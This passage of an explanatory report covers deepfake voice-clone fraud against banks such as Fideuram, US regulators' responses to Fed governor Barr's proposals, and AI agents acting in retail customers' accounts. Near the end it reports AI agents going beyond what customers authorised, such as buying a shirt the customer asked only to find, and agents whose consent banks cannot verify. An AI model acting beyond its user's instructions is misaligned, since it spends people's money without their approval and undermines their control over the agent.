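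The criminals did not need to break into any computer system, as il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) notes. The finance director made the transfers on the chairman's instructions, so the control that failed was payment approval. A second person took part, but nothing in the published accounts suggests they independently checked the request.

As at Arup, the victim's own staff made the payment, so checks on customers' identity would not have stopped it. A deepfake detector would have helped only if it had been running on the chairman's call. The chairman knew the lawyer's voice, which made the fraud more convincing, so familiarity with a speaker does not guarantee that a listener will recognise a clone.

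A call to Messina on a known number would probably have stopped the fraud. The criminals controlled the message, the phone call and the emails, which may have seemed to confirm one another. A rule requiring the finance director to confirm the request with Intesa would have protected the bank even if the chairman was convinced.

A check on the recipients, combined with a delay, might also have worked. The amount alone might not have looked suspicious, since Il Post describes it as normal for this kind of deal at a bank that manages €450 billion. But the money went to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong, and left within a few hours, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the transfers. The reports don't explain what triggered the alarm, so it is unclear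 whether the same controls could have caught the payments in time.

The alarm came late but still saved more than half the money. A Chinese bank blocked and returned over €40 million, and Milan prosecutors, working with colleagues in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank. The criminals converted about €36 million into cryptocurrency, and it is still missing. These rounded figures leave roughly €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Reuters reported that neither Molesini, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, nor any other Fideuram executive was under investigation.

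### Can small banks afford it?

Fideuram belongs to Italy's largest bank. Many American banks are far smaller and depend on core providers for their technology. According to Campbell, Barr said in his spoken remarks in April 2025 that small banks were still struggling with check fraud and simple scams. He wanted core providers to invest more in defences and make them cheap enough for small banks, and said "we have a very long way to go". Campbell's article includes no reply from core providers or community banks.

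In October 2025, Barr told community bankers that automated fraud detection had not been cost-effective for some of them because they lacked the scale of larger banks. For example, a hypothetical system costing $100,000 a year would cost $20 per customer at a bank with 5,000 customers, but two cents per customer at a bank with five million.

Barr suggested that growing AI capacity and the number of firms trying to sell AI services "may have the potential" to bring costs down. Banking Dive reported this less cautiously, as if prices had already fallen. Barr gave no prices, so his suggestion is plausible but untested.

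The closest thing to a response from community banks is a survey by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which Barr cited. Community bankers ranked cybersecurity as their greatest concern and the cost of technology second. Most said adopting new technology was very or extremely important. The share who called AI in customer support an important focus rose from 31% in 2024 to 47% in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many use AI against fraud.

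Some of the most useful defences, such as calling customers back, don't require new software. The cost of callbacks rises with the number of suspicious requests, so a small bank doesn't face the same disadvantage as when buying a detection system. At the rates in the earlier example, a bank that received 20,000 calls a year would get two from voice clones and about 200 false alarms, or roughly four a week. Its staff could probably handle those callbacks, even if the bank struggled to pay for the detector.

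## What have regulators and lawmakers done since?

A bank can start calling customers back without anyone's permission, but many of Barr's other proposals need action from regulators, police or Congress. Since the speech, federal bank regulators have asked the public for ideas on payments fraud and rewritten their guidance on the models banks use. They did not present either step as a response to Barr, and neither specifically addresses deepfakes.

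The table compares Barr's proposals for the official sector with measures that existed when he spoke and those the bank regulators took later. An empty cell means that none of these measures covers the proposal, though Congress, the states or law enforcement may still have acted on it.

| Barr's proposal | In place before the speech | Bank regulators' steps since |
|---|---|---|
| Updated guidance, scaled to bank size | 2021 guidance on confirming users' identities | Asked in 2025 whether fraud guidance is clear enough; issued guidance on models in 2026, mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets |
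| Work with core providers | 2021 rule on reporting incidents, which also covers banks' suppliers | Were simplifying guidance on suppliers in April 2026 |
| Support for research into defences | | Asked which technologies work best against fraud |
| Regulators' own use of AI to spot fraud | AI-assisted fraud detection at the Treasury | Asked whether the Reserve Banks should offer alerts about unusual payments |
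| Sharing of fraud data | Legal protection for some sharing between banks; standard categories for fraud and scams | Asked about common standards and a central database |
| Timely incident reports | 2021 rule | |
| Cooperation between police forces | Existing arrangements | |
| Heavier penalties and stronger money-laundering laws | Existing criminal and money-laundering law | |

### What already existed

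Federal agencies had already warned about deepfakes before Barr's April 2025 speech. His footnotes cite a December 2024 FBI notice about criminals' use of generative AI and advice on deepfakes from the National Security Agency. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, had also issued an alert in November 2024 about deepfakes used against financial institutions. These warnings help banks and customers know what to look for, but they don't require banks to buy better detectors or verify requests by calling back.

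Barr also said that banks must report cyber incidents in a timely way and that "regulators should too". For the banks' duty, he cited a 2021 rule that gives a bank 36 hours to tell its federal regulator about a serious computer-security incident once the bank determines that one has happened. Companies that provide services to banks, including core providers, must alert the banks affected by a serious disruption.

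That rule is poorly suited to deepfake fraud. It covers only incidents that harm computer systems or the information in them and seriously affect the bank. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to send money may leave every system working normally, as Arup said of its own case. Regulators would therefore not hear about many deepfake frauds through this rule, even if every bank reported on time.

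Banks must report suspected fraud to FinCEN in suspicious activity reports. Those reports are confidential, so filing one doesn't directly warn the next bank a criminal will try. Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from liability when they share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, provided they have registered with FinCEN and follow its conditions. FinCEN's guidance allows this to include information about the proceeds of fraud, so a bank whose customer sent money to a criminal could work with the receiving bank to trace it. But participation is voluntary, and Barr wanted sharing in real time, which Section 314(b) doesn't require.

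### The June 2025 request

On 16 June 2025, the Federal Reserve took its next step on fraud by announcing a joint request for information with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Agencies publish such requests to gather comment before deciding whether to act. Unlike Barr's speech, the request was an official action of the Federal Reserve Board, but it changed no rules.

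The Federal Reserve's *Federal bank regulatory agencies seek comment to address payments and check fraud* (2025) announced "a particular focus on check fraud". Barr had opened his speech with the forged check as the old way to steal, but the Treasury had found that check fraud was up 385% since the pandemic, even though people were writing fewer checks, according to the Federal Register's *Request for Information on Potential Actions To Address Payments Fraud* (2025). Checks accounted for about 30% of the fraud-related suspicious activity reports that banks and others filed in 2023.

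The agencies said checks are an easy target because criminals can steal them in transit and because they lack built-in security features that would reliably expose a forgery. They also carry the payer's name, account number and signature, which a thief can reuse in other frauds.

Other kinds of payments fraud were growing too. Reports to the Federal Trade Commission about fraud involving checks, wires, bank transfers and payment apps rose about 29%, from 145,358 in 2020 to more than 188,000 in 2024. Reported losses rose much faster, from $806 million to $2.99 billion, and the average loss per report nearly tripled, from about $5,500 to about $15,900. The figures don't show why, and voice clones are one of many possible causes.

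None of the 26 questions mentions AI or deepfakes. AI appears only in a footnote, in the title of a Treasury press release about a fraud detection process credited with recovering $375 million in fiscal year 2023. Starting with checks was a defensible choice, because recorded losses from AI-related fraud are small compared with those from other online crime. Banks could still raise deepfakes in their answers, since the agencies asked what tactics criminals had used and which technologies had worked best against them.

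The agencies sought comment in five areas, followed by four general questions:

- **Collaboration (four questions).** They asked what stops companies and agencies from working together, and which organisations outside banking could help.
- **Education (four questions).** They asked what kinds of teaching work, and whether consumers and the industry need different kinds.
- **Regulation and supervision (seven questions).** They asked whether existing guidance is clear and how new guidance might help small community banks. Several questions were about checks, including how banks settle disputes over who bears the loss.
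- **Data and information sharing (five questions).** They asked about common standards and whether the country needs a central database of payments fraud.
- **The Reserve Banks' own services (two questions).** The regional Reserve Banks run payment systems, so they can offer tools to the banks that use them.

In their questions about regulation, the agencies asked how often banks hold customers' money on suspicion of fraud, and how well banks respond when those customers ask about the hold. These holds are part of the friction that Barr asked customers to accept. The Board separately asked about the time limits for making deposited checks available. A shorter limit gives honest customers their money sooner but leaves the bank less time to discover a forgery. The Board said it was not proposing any change to those limits at the time.

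Barr's call for better data sharing matches the request more closely. The agencies described the collection of payments fraud data as "incomplete, non-standardized, ad hoc, and fragmented". Some companies collect no data, and others may define fraud differently or cover only one kind of payment. Victims may not report a fraud because they are ashamed, don't know whom to tell, or think reporting won't get their money back. Companies also see risks in sharing what they know.

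The agencies noted that data are especially likely to be missing for payments that the victim authorised. This gap matters a great deal for deepfake fraud, in which the victim may authorise the payment, as at Arup. The Reserve Banks and the industry had already produced standard categories for fraud in 2020 and for scams in 2024, so that banks could label similar cases consistently. The agencies asked whether to develop these categories further. Even a complete count of authorised payments would not measure deepfake fraud unless someone also recorded how the criminal had deceived the victim, and the victim may not know.

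The request's most concrete idea is confirmation of payee, which shows the sender details such as the name on the receiving account before the money is sent. The agencies asked whether the Reserve Banks should introduce it. They also asked about alerts for unusual payments and a directory of fraud contacts at other banks, which could help a bank reach the right person before the money was gone.

Confirmation of payee would be a useful extra check on who is receiving a payment, but it wouldn't show whether the payment should be made. If a caller with a cloned voice posed as a company's regular supplier and gave a new account number, the check would show that the account belonged to somebody else, however good the voice was. It would help less if the criminal asked for a payment to an unfamiliar company and controlled an account in that company's name, because the names would match. A service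 run by the Reserve Banks also might not cover foreign accounts like those that received the money from Arup and Fideuram.

The comment period closed on 18 September 2025. The agencies had said they were considering whether further action was warranted, which did not commit them to any of these ideas.

### New guidance on banks' models

On 17 April 2026, exactly a year after Barr's speech, the same three agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions by relying on a faulty model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used to comply with money-laundering law. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that can carry out tasks on its own). The OCC (2026) published the same exclusion.

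The guidance is about the models a bank uses, so leaving out generative AI doesn't tell banks to ignore the deepfakes criminals use against them. In the footnote, the agencies still expect each bank's general risk management to determine suitable controls for any tool the guidance leaves out, including the bank's own generative AI.

The guidance probably still covers many of the defences Barr recommended. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, and it still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Programs for speaker matching and synthesis detection appear to meet both conditions, but the guidance would not cover a chatbot that helps staff investigate the resulting alerts.

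The principles are sensible for a bank buying a deepfake detector. The agencies describe validating a model, normally before its first use, and then monitoring it in case its performance gets worse. They acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code or data, but say a bank should still understand how the product was designed and how well it works. This matters because detectors can do far worse on unfamiliar fakes, as Hong and colleagues found.

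However, the guidance does little to make banks follow these principles. The agencies say that supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. That resembles Barr's wish for rules "right-sized for the risk", but most community banks would have to look elsewhere for advice on choosing a detector.

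The agencies may still write something for the newer systems. The OCC said they planned to request information "in the near future" on model risk in general and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June 2026, The Financial Express (2026) still described this request as a plan, in an article that relied partly on unnamed sources. Like the 2025 request, it would gather comment without imposing rules.

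### Barr and Bowman on guardrails

Michelle Bowman, the Vice Chair for Supervision, explained the exclusion ten days after the new guidance came out. Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies might need a different approach. She wanted banks to be free to manage AI in ways that suited their structure and business, and worried that badly designed guidance would keep smaller banks from using new tools.

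Bowman also said that the Federal Reserve was shifting its supervision towards material financial risk and "prioritizing those matters that lead to a bank's failure". Fraud against individual customers rarely threatens a bank's survival, so supervisors who applied that priority strictly would rank deepfakes low. Bowman did not draw that conclusion, and the speech does not mention deepfakes or fraud.

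Bowman did discuss the AI threat from Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is good at finding weaknesses in software. Earlier in April, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Fed Chair, Jerome Powell, had called in the largest banks to talk about it. On 2 September the Federal Reserve published resources on frontier AI and cybersecurity. Finding and fixing software flaws protects banks from hacking but would not have stopped the Fideuram fraud.

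Bowman called the guidance on banks' dealings with outside companies "vague in its scope and application" and said the Federal Reserve was working to update and simplify it. This part of Bowman's programme could affect core providers, because clearer guidance might make it easier for a small bank to add a fraud detection product from another supplier. Barr had instead suggested that regulators find out directly how far core providers were building AI defences into their products. In spoken remarks in April 2025, reported by Campbell, Barr said weak cyber practices at smaller institutions could create "enormous risk" for the broader financial system as well as their own customers.

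Barr had already voiced a more general worry in November 2025, in a panel discussion at the Singapore FinTech Festival. He feared that the United States would let the pendulum "swing too far" and lower its guardrails, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). *US Fed governor cautions on easing safeguards* (Lee, 2025) reports that the warning covered private digital money as well as AI, and quotes Barr as "very bullish" on AI's effect on productivity. In his prepared speech, *AI and Central Banking* (Barr, 2025), he said that the Fed had been exploring AI in its own operations for quite some time.

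Barr and Bowman both want small banks to have access to new technology, and both think rules should depend on the risk. But Barr was more worried that banks would adopt AI with too few safeguards, while Bowman was more worried that safeguards would keep banks from adopting it. Barr made his remark five months before the new guidance, so he was not judging it.

Barr said in the deepfake speech that testing slows down companies' defences, which supports Bowman's side. If lighter guidance shortens that process, banks might get useful defences sooner. But a detector that nobody has tested on unfamiliar fakes may give a bank false confidence, so cutting paperwork for a low-risk tool is very different from skipping a test on new voice clones. Neither official offered evidence on whether lighter supervision had made fraud more or less common.

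Bowman was also working on AI internationally, as chair of a committee of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from many countries. By July 2026, the FSB had published a draft report on sound practices for adopting AI. Bowman (2026), in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, said the aim was to finish the report later that year. The report is about financial firms' use of AI, so it is separate from Barr's proposals for consistent cybercrime laws and cooperation between police forces.

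### AI agents in customers' accounts

On 16 November 2026, Barr told a conference on AI in finance that large banks were now finding AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts, a problem he had not raised in the deepfake speech. He described the November speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), as the fourth he had devoted entirely to AI in a year.

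The banks could not verify whether these agents were authentic, whether the customer had consented, or whether the agents' actions matched the customer's instructions. An agent might be authentic and have the customer's consent but still not follow the instructions. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt, but not to buy one, and then sees a charge for it. Several companies handle parts of the transaction, and each can check only the part it sees. The bank's record of the payment may look ordinary and not show what the customer asked for.

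AI agents pose a different problem from voice clones. A criminal using a voice clone impersonates the customer, so the bank must keep the criminal out. But an agent may be working for the customer, so blocking every agent would also block customers who chose to use one. Multi-factor authentication doesn't solve the problem either, because a customer can log in properly and then hand control to an agent that does more than it should.

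Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, quotes the safeguards Barr wanted: strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what an agent can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. Consent for specific actions would address the shirt purchase most directly, because the customer would have to approve it. It would also make the agent less convenient, so a bank might require it only for large payments or new recipients.

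That article's headline overstates what Barr said. He said that agents had tried to act and that banks couldn't verify whether they had permission, not that agents had gotten into accounts without it. He didn't name the banks, so there is no way to tell how many of the agents belonged to criminals and how many to customers who had told them to pay a bill.

Barr's larger concern in this speech was financial stability. Agents could detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and immediately move customers' deposits, so a bank run might unfold in minutes. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he also warned that traders using similar AI models might all react the same way, though he said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. The short delays that help banks stop fraud could also slow a run, but delaying withdrawals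 during a panic might frighten other depositors.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, which would address part of the agent problem. According to Fortune, the bill defines a type of agent that a user authorises to act in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. Such agents would generally have to keep real-time records of what they do for the user.

Those records would help settle a dispute about the shirt after the purchase. To prevent the purchase, the bank would need to see the agent's limits in a form the agent could not alter before it released the money. A criminal's agent might keep no records or forge them, so banks would also need a reliable way to recognise agents that follow the rules.
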